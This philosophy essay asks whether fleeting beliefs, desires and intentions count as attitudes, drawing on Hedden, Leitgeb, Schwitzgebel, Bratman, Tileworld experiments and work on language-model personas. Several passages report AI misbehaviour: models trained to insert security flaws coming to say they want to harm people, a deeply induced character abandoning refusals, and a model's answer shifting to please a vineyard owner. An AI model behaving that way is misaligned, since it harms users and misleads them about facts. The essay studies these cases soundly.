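If rationality required an agent's beliefs at different times to agree, agents that changed quickly would often be irrational, and on Davidson's and Dennett's accounts this would count against their having beliefs at all. Defenders of time-slice rationality deny that rationality requires this. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), argues that what people ought to believe at a given time does not depend directly on what they believe at other times, and that they should treat their own past and future opinions as they would treat other people's. Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), holds that what is rational for someone at a time depends entirely on their mental states at that time, and that whether they are rational overall follows from whether they are rational at each moment.

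The usual rule for changing degrees of belief does connect different times. If someone learns E and nothing else, their new probability for H should be

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E),

the probability that they previously gave to H on the supposition that E is true. Suppose that Jay thinks Sally is as likely to come as not. He also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of seeing her car outside if she is there and a 20 per cent chance if she isn't. When he sees the car, he should become 80 per cent confident that she is there. Hedden would usually reach the same answer, but for a different reason: this is how confident Jay should be on all the evidence he has now. If Jay had taken a drug that changed his opinions while he slept, Hedden would not ask him to get back into line with yesterday's.

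The main argument for requiring attitudes to be connected over time is that people who change their minds without new evidence can make trades that are certain to lose money. Suppose Jay is 80 per cent confident that Sally will come, and pays £8 for a ticket worth £10 if she does. A minute later, having learnt nothing, he is 20 per cent confident and sells the ticket for £2. He has lost £6 whether or not she comes. But Jay and his wife could lose the same amount from a joint bank account if one of them bought the ticket and the other sold it, and we would not conclude that either was irrational. The dispute is about whether Jay has a reason to agree with his earlier self that he doesn't have for agreeing with his wife. Hedden thinks he has none. If the evidence allows only one degree of confidence, Jay was irrational at one or both times, but on Hedden's view the change was not a further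 mistake.

These arguments remove an objection to brief attitudes, but they don't prove that any exist, because Hedden and Moss assume that someone can have beliefs at a moment and ask what those beliefs should be. Brief intentions are harder to defend, since on Michael Bratman's account intentions are useful in large part because they settle in advance what we will do.

Reasoning also takes time, so an agent that existed only for a moment could not draw a conclusion or act on one. Jago's model of belief in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* helps show how serious this is. He objects that, on the intentional stance, people have too many beliefs, since a student who knows the axioms of a theory would believe every theorem. Jago starts instead with what the agent has accepted or directly observed, then adds conclusions one inference at a time. These form a branching tree, and the observer attributes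 the beliefs that the agent could reach in a limited number of steps. An agent who sees black clouds and knows that they bring rain needs very few steps to decide to take an umbrella, while proving a difficult theorem may take thousands.

If each step of reasoning takes half a second and a belief lasts two seconds, the agent can take at most four steps before losing the belief. A very brief belief can therefore support only a short chain of reasoning. Jago allows that someone can believe a premise without having drawn an obvious conclusion from it, so a state that disappears before the agent can draw that conclusion may still have been a belief. But a state that disappeared before it could affect any inference, answer or movement would not help explain anything.

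Defenders of brief attitudes can accept a minimum duration, as Davidson did when he wrote that beliefs cannot be momentary. On this version of the view, a belief must last long enough to have some effect in the agent that has it, so the minimum depends on how quickly the agent works. In half a second, a person has time to duck but not to plan a holiday, and a computer can do a great deal.

### Attributing beliefs that update at every step

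McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical treatment of attitudes that may change whenever the agent does anything. At each time step, a system receives an input and produces an action. An observer knows the system's policy, or how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, the observer describes an imaginary environment, including the events in it that would count as success. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would give a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment need not resemble the real one, since the agent may have false beliefs.

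McGregor and colleagues prove that whenever an attribution is permissible for a system before a step, a revised version is permissible afterwards. The revision follows a form of Bayes' rule that they call value-laden filtering. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding immediately and entering room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart or sense whether it has succeeded. Button A brings success in room X and button B in room Y. Since the robot needs to succeed only once, it should press B, which helps if its first attempt failed.

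By the ordinary Bayes' rule, the robot should be 90 per cent confident that it is in X, which makes pressing B look like a mistake. Value-laden filtering also assumes that the robot has not succeeded yet, so the observer attributes to it certainty that it is in Y. Alternatively, the observer can redescribe the goal so that later successes do not count. The robot then remains 90 per cent confident that it is in X, and presses B because nothing it does in X matters. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, and under either one the observer can attribute a new state at each step without assuming that any of them lasts longer.

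However, permissible attributions are too easy to find. For any system whose behaviour involves no chance, we can imagine an environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal policy, because any departure from it would permanently rule out success. A thermostat could thus "believe" that it must do exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework does not yet identify which attributions are natural or useful. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes testing whether a system's internal physical changes are consistent with its holding beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them. McGregor and colleagues note that these interpretations are not unique either, so an interpretivist still needs something like Lederman and Mahowald's criteria to choose between them.

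The guarantee that beliefs can update also fails for some agents with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver comes to two identical junctions and must leave at the second to get home, but he can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always leaves, he exits too early, and if he never leaves, he misses both exits. His best policy is to toss a coin at each junction, which gets him home a quarter of the time. If he updated his belief after passing the first junction, he would always leave at the second, but he still tosses a coin there.

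At each junction, we can still say that the driver wants to get home and doesn't know where he is. But we can't treat his later state as an update of his earlier one. A limited agent is guaranteed to avoid this problem if, whenever it is capable of two policies, it is also capable of switching from one to the other after a particular series of events. The driver can't do this because he would have to remember the events. So an agent can have a series of brief attitudes without having beliefs that develop over time, because developing beliefs also requires the agent to carry something forward from one moment to the next.

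### Brief attitudes in language models

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretivists have a case for attributing attitudes to language models. They imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Such answers are easy to predict if we suppose that the model believes what we told it, but nobody could work them out by hand from its weights. If the model invents a job for Lu at Harvard, we can also expect it to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. Such a belief may begin and end within one conversation, but it meets interpretivists' criteria while it lasts. If the model's answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the belief would no longer explain them, and if all its answers were like that, interpretivists would deny that it had any beliefs.

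Some critics object that a language model only predicts the next token. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats a model's initial training task as a complete description of what the trained model does. Their reply leaves open whether a model has beliefs, which they think we should investigate by studying trained models.

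Lederman and Mahowald's more distinctive argument concerns names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had used the name for him before, its reference can't have come from the training data. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. Such an intention in the model would explain how the name refers.

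They consider whether people could have supplied the intention instead. Human feedback in training doesn't seem necessary, because they expect models without it could produce such names too. The developers' and the user's purposes don't seem necessary either, since the name would still seem to refer if the developers had built the model for something else, or if a random process had produced the prompt. They think the most promising suggestion is that readers give the name its meaning. But suppose a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. English speakers could use the sound to predict the next day's weather, though the frog would not be using an English word.

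The argument provides some evidence for intentions in language models, as Lederman and Mahowald claim, but it is far from conclusive. They acknowledge that one could deny that the invented name refers to anything, or develop a theory on which introducing a name requires no intention. A reader may also recognise Robespierre from the description alone. If they are right, though, the intention is brief. It has to last long enough for the model to use the name consistently in its answer, but it need not carry over to a separate conversation.

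In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) require more than a good fit with behaviour, and ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of internal representations. Their main example is a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the board or the rules. Probes trained on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Other experiments indicate that such internal states affect what models write. A move in Othello turns over the opponent's trapped discs, so a model that represents the board correctly has to change its representation every turn. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in activations, which are temporary, so they do not rule out a representation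 because it is brief.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models meet the second condition. The way models play games suggests that they may form plans of the kind that beliefs and desires require, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Outputs can be stable in this way even if individual beliefs are not. A chess computer's beliefs about the board change with every move, while it remains disposed to play for checkmate. But if a model's goals changed as often as its beliefs about the board, it might have no disposition robust enough to meet the condition.

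## The view that belief and intention must be stable

Wittgenstein remarks that people put love to the test, but not pain. Nobody says that a pain wasn't a true pain "or it would not have gone off so quickly". Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, interprets this as a contrast between states that are complete at every moment and states that need time to run their course. Someone can be in pain for only one second, but cannot love for only one second. If belief and intention must be stable, they are like love. If Jay is certain at 7.41 that Sally has cancelled and certain at 7.42 that she is coming, and nothing has happened to change his mind, then on this view he believed neither.

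The view is hard to defend if "stable" means lasting for a minimum time. Mole imagines that Smith looks up Jones's telephone number and knows it until an announcement of the lottery numbers makes her forget it. Surely she knew the number, however soon the announcement came. A minimum duration would also make what people believe now depend on what happens to them later. Suppose Jay hears that Sally has cancelled, reaches for his coat, and faints. If a belief had to last ten minutes, his fainting would mean that he never believed she had cancelled, and we could not explain why he reached for his coat.

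A more promising question is whether the attitude would have survived pressure. Persistence is how long an attitude lasts, while resilience is how well it would survive new information or pressure, whether or not any arrives. Jay's belief may have been resilient even though he fainted a second later, and an opinion that nobody ever questions can last for decades without being resilient.

### Belief as stably high probability

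We can describe Jay's opinions by saying how confident he is, as a probability, or by saying simply that he believes something or doesn't. If we connect the two by saying that he believes whatever he is at least 99 per cent confident of, his beliefs can contradict one another. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, he would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises in a bigger lottery, unless he has to be certain of everything he believes.

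*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb 2014) avoids the contradiction by requiring a believed proposition to have a stably high probability. A proposition's probability is stably high if it is above one half and would stay above one half whatever the agent learned, as long as the new information did not rule the proposition out. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 99 per cent, but it fails this requirement because its probability would drop to exactly one half if Jay learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

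Suppose that one of four people invited Sally to the party. Jay gives Ann a probability of 0.5, Ben 0.3, Cara 0.15 and Dev 0.05. "It was Ann or Ben" has a probability of 0.8. The worst news that is compatible with it is that it wasn't Ann. The probability of "Ann or Ben" would then be

0.3/(0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.6,

so the proposition passes. "It was Ann, Cara or Dev" starts at 0.7, but if Jay learned that it was Ben or Dev, it would fall to 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14, and so it fails. There is a quick way to check any proposition of this kind. It passes if the least likely possibility it includes is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. Ben's 0.3 is more than the 0.2 that Cara and Dev have between them, whereas Dev's 0.05 is less than Ben's 0.3.

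Jay can therefore believe that it was Ann or Ben, and anything that follows from this, such as that it wasn't Dev. These beliefs are exactly the propositions with a probability of at least 0.8, and they cannot contradict one another, because they would all be true if it was Ann or Ben. He could also be more cautious and believe only that it wasn't Dev, which has a probability of 0.95 and passes as well. Leitgeb lets the agent's interests, attention and stakes decide between these options.

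The test measures resilience and sets no minimum for persistence. If Cara owns up a minute later, Jay has to drop his belief that it was Ann or Ben, and he will have held a perfectly rational belief for one minute. If the evidence changes fast, his beliefs should too. On the other hand, he could remain 70 per cent confident that it wasn't Ben for the rest of his life, because nobody mentioned the subject again, and this would still not be a belief. (Researchers can test the resilience of a language model's answers by challenging them.)

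All the same, a rational agent cannot expect to reverse its confident opinions again and again. Suppose that Jay revises his probabilities by the usual rule and that the question is about a fixed fact, such as who invited Sally. If he is 80 per cent confident of an answer, he should think there is at most a one in four chance that his confidence will ever fall to 20 per cent or lower. If the chance were greater, the average of the probabilities he might end up with would be below 80 per cent, even if he became certain of the answer in every other case, so he should already be less confident. The chance of climbing back from 20 to 80 per cent is also at most one in four, so ten such reversals have a chance of less than one in a million. If Jay goes through ten in an evening, an observer has good reason to think that he isn't weighing the evidence properly, or that someone is misleading him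 in a way he hasn't allowed for. The limit does not apply to beliefs about things that change, such as whether a rabbit is in view.

### Lotteries and irrelevant coins

Staffel (2015) argues in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* that stably high probability is not what we ordinarily mean by belief. People with a lottery ticket don't usually believe that it will lose, however long the odds, or they would throw it away. Leitgeb's test gives the right result for a fair lottery if the agent considers each ticket separately. But Staffel describes another lottery whose six tickets have chances of 50, 30, 11, 5, 3 and 1 per cent. "Ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" passes the test, so the holder of ticket 3 may believe that she will lose despite an 11 per cent chance of winning, while someone with a 1 per cent chance in the fair lottery may not believe that she will lose.

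Staffel then gives the same numbers to six people who watched a football match, one of whom climbed over the fence without paying. The only evidence is how common fence-jumping was in each person's seating section. It seems wrong to believe on this evidence that any particular person is innocent, but Leitgeb's theory permits it for four of the six. Staffel suggests that we hold back because our evidence would be the same if we were wrong. Seeing someone's ticket is different, since a fence-jumper would not have had one. If this is right, belief depends on the kind of evidence an agent has as well as on how confident the agent is and would remain.

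Staffel makes a further objection, using slightly different numbers. Suppose that while Jay is thinking about who invited Sally, he starts to wonder whether a tossed coin landed heads or tails. Each of his four possibilities now splits into two equally likely ones. He could learn that either it was Ben and the coin landed heads, or it was Cara or Dev. The probability of "It was Ann or Ben" would then fall to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. The proposition no longer passes, although the coin has nothing to do with the party.

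This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the theory to separate stable beliefs from passing ones. Under the theory, an agent can gain or lose a belief just by considering a different question, without any new evidence, so an agent whose attention shifted quickly would also change its beliefs quickly. Leitgeb could say that some ways of dividing up the possibilities are more natural than others, or appeal again to the agent's interests and stakes. Staffel replies that if those factors decide what we believe, they may do so without stable probability.

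Resilience may still matter for some of what we do with beliefs. In *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, Leitgeb argues that if beliefs have stably high probability, decisions based on them will fit with decisions based on the probabilities. Jay can then plan his evening on the assumption that it was Ann or Ben without recalculating each time he hears something new. In his reply, Richard Pettigrew suggests that there may be several kinds of belief state, each with some of the roles that Leitgeb gives to a single kind. If so, a state could be too unstable to plan with and still explain why someone ducked.

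### Belief as a broad pattern of dispositions

Leitgeb's test concerns only how confident an agent would be. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, thinks that an agent has an attitude if her dispositions to act, feel and think match the pattern that people ordinarily associate with it closely enough. Someone who regards her colleagues as talented, for example, will say so if the subject comes up, seek their advice, expect good comments from them, feel some pride at being among them, and not be surprised when they win prizes. Schwitzgebel compares this with being extraverted, which also consists in fitting a recognisable pattern. A single lapse doesn't matter if something excuses it, such as a foul mood.

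An inner state that doesn't produce the pattern is not enough for belief. Schwitzgebel imagines that a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in the part of Andi's mind that is supposed to hold her beliefs. But Andi would guess that a newborn giraffe is three feet tall at most, and would be astonished if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel uses the case against theories on which storing the sentence would be enough for her to believe it.

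He describes an attitude as "a temporary or habitual posture of the mind", so he does not require it to last. Someone can want a plum rather than a peach for just a minute. She may do very little in that minute, but her desire still involves a broad pattern of things she would do and feel in the right circumstances. She would reach past the peaches, pay slightly more for the plum, and be disappointed to find it rotten.

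Breadth does rule out some rapidly changing states, however, because a disposition has to cover a range of normal circumstances, and being asked another question is one of them. If Jay says that Sally has cancelled but would take it back as soon as anyone asked him what he was going to do about it, he lacks many of the dispositions that go with believing it. His state fails because so little would have followed from it while it lasted, and it would fail even if nobody asked him anything all evening. The stability view is strongest here, since a state that would disappear at the next question, whatever it was, is not much of a belief on Schwitzgebel's account.

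In 2023 Schwitzgebel argued that the language models of that time lacked the broad pattern of dispositions that belief requires. Most chatbots then could do little except write text, so a belief could affect little besides the model's answers. Many models now also run programs, search for information and use other software, so an observer can compare, for instance, what a model writes about a file with what it does to the file. This makes it easier to test whether a model has the pattern, but a model may still fail the test.

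### Attributions that are neither true nor false

Sometimes a person shows only part of the pattern. Tumulty's *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior* (2014) describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that intelligence does not differ by race. Yet she is more surprised when a student of colour asks a sophisticated question than when a white student does, and she tries harder to find the good idea in a muddled essay when its author is white. Does she believe that the races are equally intelligent?

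Some philosophers think there must be a definite answer to what Juliet believes. She may have two contradictory beliefs that guide her behaviour at different times. She may have only the egalitarian belief, together with some other state that interferes with it, such as the automatic association that Tamar Gendler calls an "alief". Or she may have only the racist belief, in which case we need another explanation for what she says. Tumulty prefers Schwitzgebel's answer that Juliet is in between. We can describe how she tends to speak, feel and mark essays, but it is neither true nor false that she believes in equality. Tumulty objects that the other answers rely on the assumption that if Juliet falls short of one attitude, she must fully have another.

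People can still make useful belief attributions when a case is in-between. Suppose a student asks an older student whether Juliet is one of those professors who think white students are smarter. According to Schwitzgebel, as Tumulty reports his view, the older student can say yes without misleading anyone, because both understand that the question is about what Juliet's classes are like. The same answer might mislead someone who wanted to know how she votes or which charities she supports.

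Juliet's mixture of dispositions may stay the same for her whole career, so an attitude can be indeterminate without being unstable. An attitude can also be unstable but determinate at most moments. Suppose that all of Jay's relevant dispositions switched every ten minutes between those of someone who believes that Sally is coming and those of someone who believes that she isn't. At most moments of the evening, he would have a definite belief. Questions about his belief would lack a true answer only if they concerned the moments of transition or the evening as a whole, such as what he believed at the party. An observer could avoid questions about the whole evening by asking about a shorter period. That would not help with an agent that says one thing while doing another, because its conflicting dispositions are present at the same time.

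Tumulty also notes that, on this approach, a single episode is rarely enough to establish a belief. Juliet can sincerely think "racial justice is so important" without yet having all the beliefs she would need for the thought to guide her. The same caution applies to any attribution that rests on one answer from a rapidly changing agent.

### Intention and reconsideration

The case for requiring stability is stronger for intentions. Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from the fact that people have limited time to think, so it helps to settle some questions in advance by forming intentions. If Jay decides at lunchtime to stay in, he can stop weighing up the party and start thinking about what to cook. He can also turn down other invitations without considering them in detail, and his wife can make plans that depend on his being at home. None of this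 works if he reopens the question every few minutes. Bratman therefore thinks that plans should resist reconsideration, though not in all circumstances, and Jay should think again if his kitchen catches fire.

Computer scientists adopted these ideas to design software that has to act in a changing world. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a type of program with beliefs, desires and intentions, which represent its information, its motives and the results of its deliberation. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify when an agent may give up a goal. An agent has a "persistent goal" if it wants something to be true later, believes that it isn't true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. In a more flexible version, the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing in the reason for it. An agent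 intends an action, roughly, if it has a persistent goal of doing it knowingly.

This definition helps to distinguish what Jay intends from what he merely expects, because he would keep pursuing only what he intends. He knows that staying at home will disappoint his host. If he were locked out of his house, he would look for another way in, but if the host turned out not to mind, Jay would not look for another way to disappoint him.

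Despite its name, a persistent goal need not last long. If Jay decides to go to the party and hears a second later that the host has called it off, he may drop the goal at once. Whether a goal is persistent depends on what would make the agent give it up, as with belief in Leitgeb's theory. A software agent might change tasks twenty times in an hour because its user keeps changing the instructions. It could still have a persistent goal each time, since its reason for doing each task was that the user wanted it done. If it abandoned a task because it came across an unrelated web page, its goal of doing that task would not have been persistent.

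In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how an agent's degree of commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered as often as they could. Bold agents tended to do better when the world changed slowly, but cautious agents could do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner when a plan had become pointless or a better opportunity had come up.

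In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also needed fuel and earned more for matching tiles to holes of the same shape. She combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 speeds of change and ran each combination 51 times, for 80,000 units of simulated time per run. The most committed agent outperformed the least committed one at every speed. Its advantage was small and statistically insignificant in the slowest world, grew as the world changed faster, and then shrank to insignificance in the fastest. The t statistic, which compares the difference between the agents with the variation between runs, was 1.1 at a speed of 1, 7.0 at a speed of 20 and 0.7 at a speed of 60.

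Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects of speed. In a faster world, an agent has more new options and less time to consider them, so it does better to ignore most of them. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one does more harm. At the highest speed, both agents failed at almost everything.

An invented example shows how commitment can be an advantage in one fast world and a handicap in another. An agent walks towards a hole ten steps away, at one step per unit of time. When it fills the hole, or finds that the hole has closed, another opens ten steps away. One agent never checks on the way whether its hole is still open, and the others check after every step. These are the average numbers of holes that they fill in 1,000 units of time:

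| Agent | Holes close at a rate of 0.01 per unit | Holes close at a rate of 0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 90 | 37 |
| Checks, at a cost of 0.1 units each time | 86 | 47 |
| Checks, at a cost of 1 unit each time | 45 | 14 |

If checking takes little time, the agent that never checks does slightly better in the slow world and much worse in the fast one. If checking takes as long as a step, it does better in both. How much an agent should resist reconsidering therefore depends on how much time and effort thinking takes, as well as on how fast the world changes. An agent that could think instantly and effortlessly would have much less use for commitment, unless other people were relying on its plans.

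These experiments support Bratman's explanation of why limited agents benefit from stable intentions, but they give less support to the claim that an unstable state cannot be an intention. The cautious agent in Tileworld has a plan at each moment and acts on it, even if it is about to replace that plan with another. A pianist's intention to play the next note may last less than a second, which is long enough to guide the movement. So a reasonable minimum is that an intention must be able to control the agent's behaviour until the time for action, unless the agent finds a reason to reconsider. If Jay would forget his decision to stay in before he finished saying it aloud, he would not yet have decided anything about his evening.

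### Whether desire needs to last

Most of the arguments for stable intentions don't apply to desires, because desiring to do something doesn't settle whether to do it. At six Jay can want to go to the party, at seven he can want to stay in, and at eight he can want both. We might think him indecisive, but we would have no reason to deny that he had any of these desires. A desire can come and go with hunger or mood and still explain what someone did while it lasted, as in Davidson's case of Dora and the fun wheel. A desire also doesn't have to survive new evidence in the way that Leitgeb requires of a belief. Someone may stop wanting a plum because she has smelled fresh bread, even though the smell gave her no evidence about plums.

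A fleeting desire, like a brief belief, must still make a difference while it lasts. It could be real even if it changes too fast for anyone to measure its strength from a series of choices.

Other attitudes of the same general kind do seem to need time. Schwitzgebel describes valuing one's marriage as a way of living that involves working through tensions without resentment, being ready to compromise one's career, and not seriously considering an affair. Someone who met this description only for ten minutes after an argument would briefly have wanted to save the marriage, but would hardly have valued it. Schwitzgebel adds that love may require tendencies that actually show themselves, not just ones that would if the occasion arose. So we usually claim more when we say that a rapidly changing agent values or cares about something than when we attribute a desire to it.

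### Stability that comes from being held to one's word

People benefit from the stability of other people's attitudes as well as their own. In *Attitudes for Agents in Dynamic Worlds*, Au and Parameswaran give simulated firefighting agents "attitudes" in the social psychologist's sense of general tendencies to favour or oppose something. They argue that an agent should keep an attitude for a reasonable time, partly so that other agents can predict some of its behaviour. Their agents with fixed attitudes coped with rapid change much better than an agent without any. But the experiments reported in detail measured how well agents saved property and stayed alive, so the results do not show that the agents became easier to predict.

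The demand for predictability can itself make people's beliefs and intentions more stable. In "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that folk psychology is a way of regulating minds as well as reading them. Children learn how someone who claims to believe or intend something is supposed to act, and other people correct them when they fall short. As adults, they try to live up to what they say about themselves, and they explain or apologise when they don't. If Jay tells his wife that he is staying in and then puts on his coat, she will ask him why. Knowing this makes him less likely to change his mind without a reason.

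Tadeusz Zawidzki develops a similar idea in *Mindshaping* (2013). Behaviour fits so many combinations of beliefs and desires that he doubts people could predict one another well just by working out which combination is correct. He thinks they succeed because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms have already made them similar. On this account, some of the assumptions about rationality that people use to interpret one another are true because people have made one another conform to them.

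Tumulty also favours a view of folk psychology on which attributing an attitude to someone can help to shape it. In another of her examples, Colin agreed enthusiastically with his partner Frances that they would share the housework equally, but he is slow to notice the laundry and finds it hard to make himself do it. It may now be neither true nor false that he believes in sharing the work. If Frances treats him as someone who does and holds him to it, he may start to notice the laundry, and the attribution may become true. He may stop trying, though, if she decides that he never meant it.

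This cannot be the only source of stable attitudes. We can predict a mouse from what it believes about cats and cheese, although nobody holds it accountable for being consistent. Some of Carlsmith and Davidson's subjects also became more consistent without anyone pointing out their inconsistencies. McGeer and Zawidzki could reply that these subjects had spent their whole lives among people who expected them to be consistent. That may be true, but the experiment gives no evidence for it.

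A user can hold a language model to what it said earlier in a conversation. In a new conversation, the model usually has only the user's word for what it said before. The user may get consistent answers by reminding it, just as Frances may get a clean kitchen by reminding Colin. But to know whether the attitude was stable before the reminder, we have to find out what Colin or the model would have done without one.

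## The view that the attitudes belong to a longer-lasting character or system

Attitudes can seem to change because an observer attributes them to the wrong subject. Someone who rings a helpline twice and gets contradictory advice may think the adviser has changed her mind, when in fact two advisers answered, each with a settled opinion. Similarly, an actor may threaten a king on stage and thank a taxi driver afterwards, but the threat belonged to his character. Some philosophers and AI researchers think much of the apparent inconsistency of language models has the same source, though they disagree about what the right subject is. The main candidates are the weights, a running copy of the model on some piece of hardware, a single conversation, and a persona, which is a character with its own apparent beliefs and aims.

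### Chalmers on what we talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers first sets aside whether language models really have beliefs. He says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists would call these states beliefs, but people who reject interpretivism can use the new term too. Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which quasi-believes that a flat has a certain layout and quasi-desires to cover it. Chalmers accepts that a model may be too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs on some subjects, but thinks that current models are consistent enough on many others.

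He then asks what has these quasi-beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he wants a subject that actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs, lasts through a conversation, forms a single system, and has a coherent set of beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have.

The weights last longest, and they could explain attitudes that appear in every conversation, such as a belief that Paris is in France. But Chalmers rejects the model as the subject, partly because it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, and partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. The model also doesn't change during a conversation. If a user mentions that her daughter is allergic to nuts, and the model later leaves nuts out of a recipe, something has acquired a belief about the daughter while the weights stayed the same.

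A running copy does change as it works. But a company may process a user's first message on a machine in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, while each machine also handles other people's conversations. The copy that first processed the news about the allergy may have no part in writing the recipe. So although the machine persists, it doesn't keep one coherent set of attitudes for long.

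The conversation is a better candidate, since we can treat the model as it runs on one conversation as a single thing, whatever hardware runs it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it with the shopping cart on a website, which is real and keeps its contents even if no single machine holds it throughout. A conversation can hold the belief about the allergy, a plan for the recipe and any goals the user sets. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman attribute desires at this level too. By default the desires are to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the prompt can add others.

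Because some products switch models in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers prefers to identify the subject with a "thread", a series of running copies that each receive the text of the conversation from the one before. He thinks of this handover as a kind of memory. Beckmann and Butlin think that a switch between models ends one mind and starts another. In one of their examples, a Claude model had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in its activations before it had written the first word of the line, which then ended with "rabbit". If another model had taken over after two words, it would have received the text without the activations, and might have ended the line with "habit". But if the text mentioned an allergy, both models could learn of it. Whether a subject survives the switch may therefore depend on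 which of its attitudes we want to explain.

Jonathan Birch denies that anything with a mind lasts through a conversation. Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) reports his argument that each step is a separate event and that only the text connects them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward stored activations, including plans such as the one to end on "rabbit". However, when a conversation moves to a new server, the same model usually rebuilds almost identical activations from the text, so Birch could answer that the text still connects the steps. Keeling and Street instead locate the character in the exchange between the user and the model. They compare it with the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. If a user scolds a chatbot for being condescending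 and the character is then quicker to apologise, its later states depend on its earlier ones in the way that a continuous mind requires, whichever machine produced them.

### Role-play and personas

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can continue a text as many kinds of speaker would. We can say the character believes something, much as we say Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, without saying that the model believes it.

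They add that a model may not have settled on one character. Suppose it says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user gives up after ten questions and regenerates the model's reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all of which fit its earlier answers. The model never chose an object, so it hasn't changed its mind. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a later paper by Shanahan, suggests that what a model's "I" refers to may also vary with context.

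Attributing attitudes to a character would make them no more stable if a model could take on any character equally easily, but later accounts hold that training strongly favours one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many personas from human writing, and that further training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code also start saying they want to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappears when the training examples include a request for insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of obedience.

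Beckmann and Butlin use the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs in different contexts, and they treat most roles as shallower. They report that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but that a model no longer refuses them when researchers have induced the character more deeply. A persona can therefore keep its values while its role changes. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both the view that a persona is an individual within one conversation and the view that it is the machinery in a model that produces the same character in many conversations. On the second view, a user who loses her account and gets a favourite character to reappear in a new conversation is talking to the same individual, although it remembers nothing about her.

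Some of a model's beliefs vary more than others when it takes on a different identity. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models surveys designed for people. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher did not affect its answers about whether the world is good, safe, enticing or alive, and telling it that it was a tax accountant had only small effects. The same instructions had larger effects on answers to a survey about subjects such as human nature and society. For example, models told that they were tax accountants were more in favour of hierarchical authority. This suggests that a model's most general beliefs may belong to something broader than a persona. But the instructions were only a sentence long and may have changed the model's role without changing its underlying persona.

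### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks a model whether a daily glass of wine is good for the heart, and the answer is no. In a separate conversation, a user who has mentioned that he owns a vineyard asks the same question, and the answer is yes. Each answer stays the same when a tester repeats the question many times from that point in the conversation, so the difference is not due to chance. If we attribute beliefs on the basis of these answers, the candidates for what holds those beliefs compare as follows.

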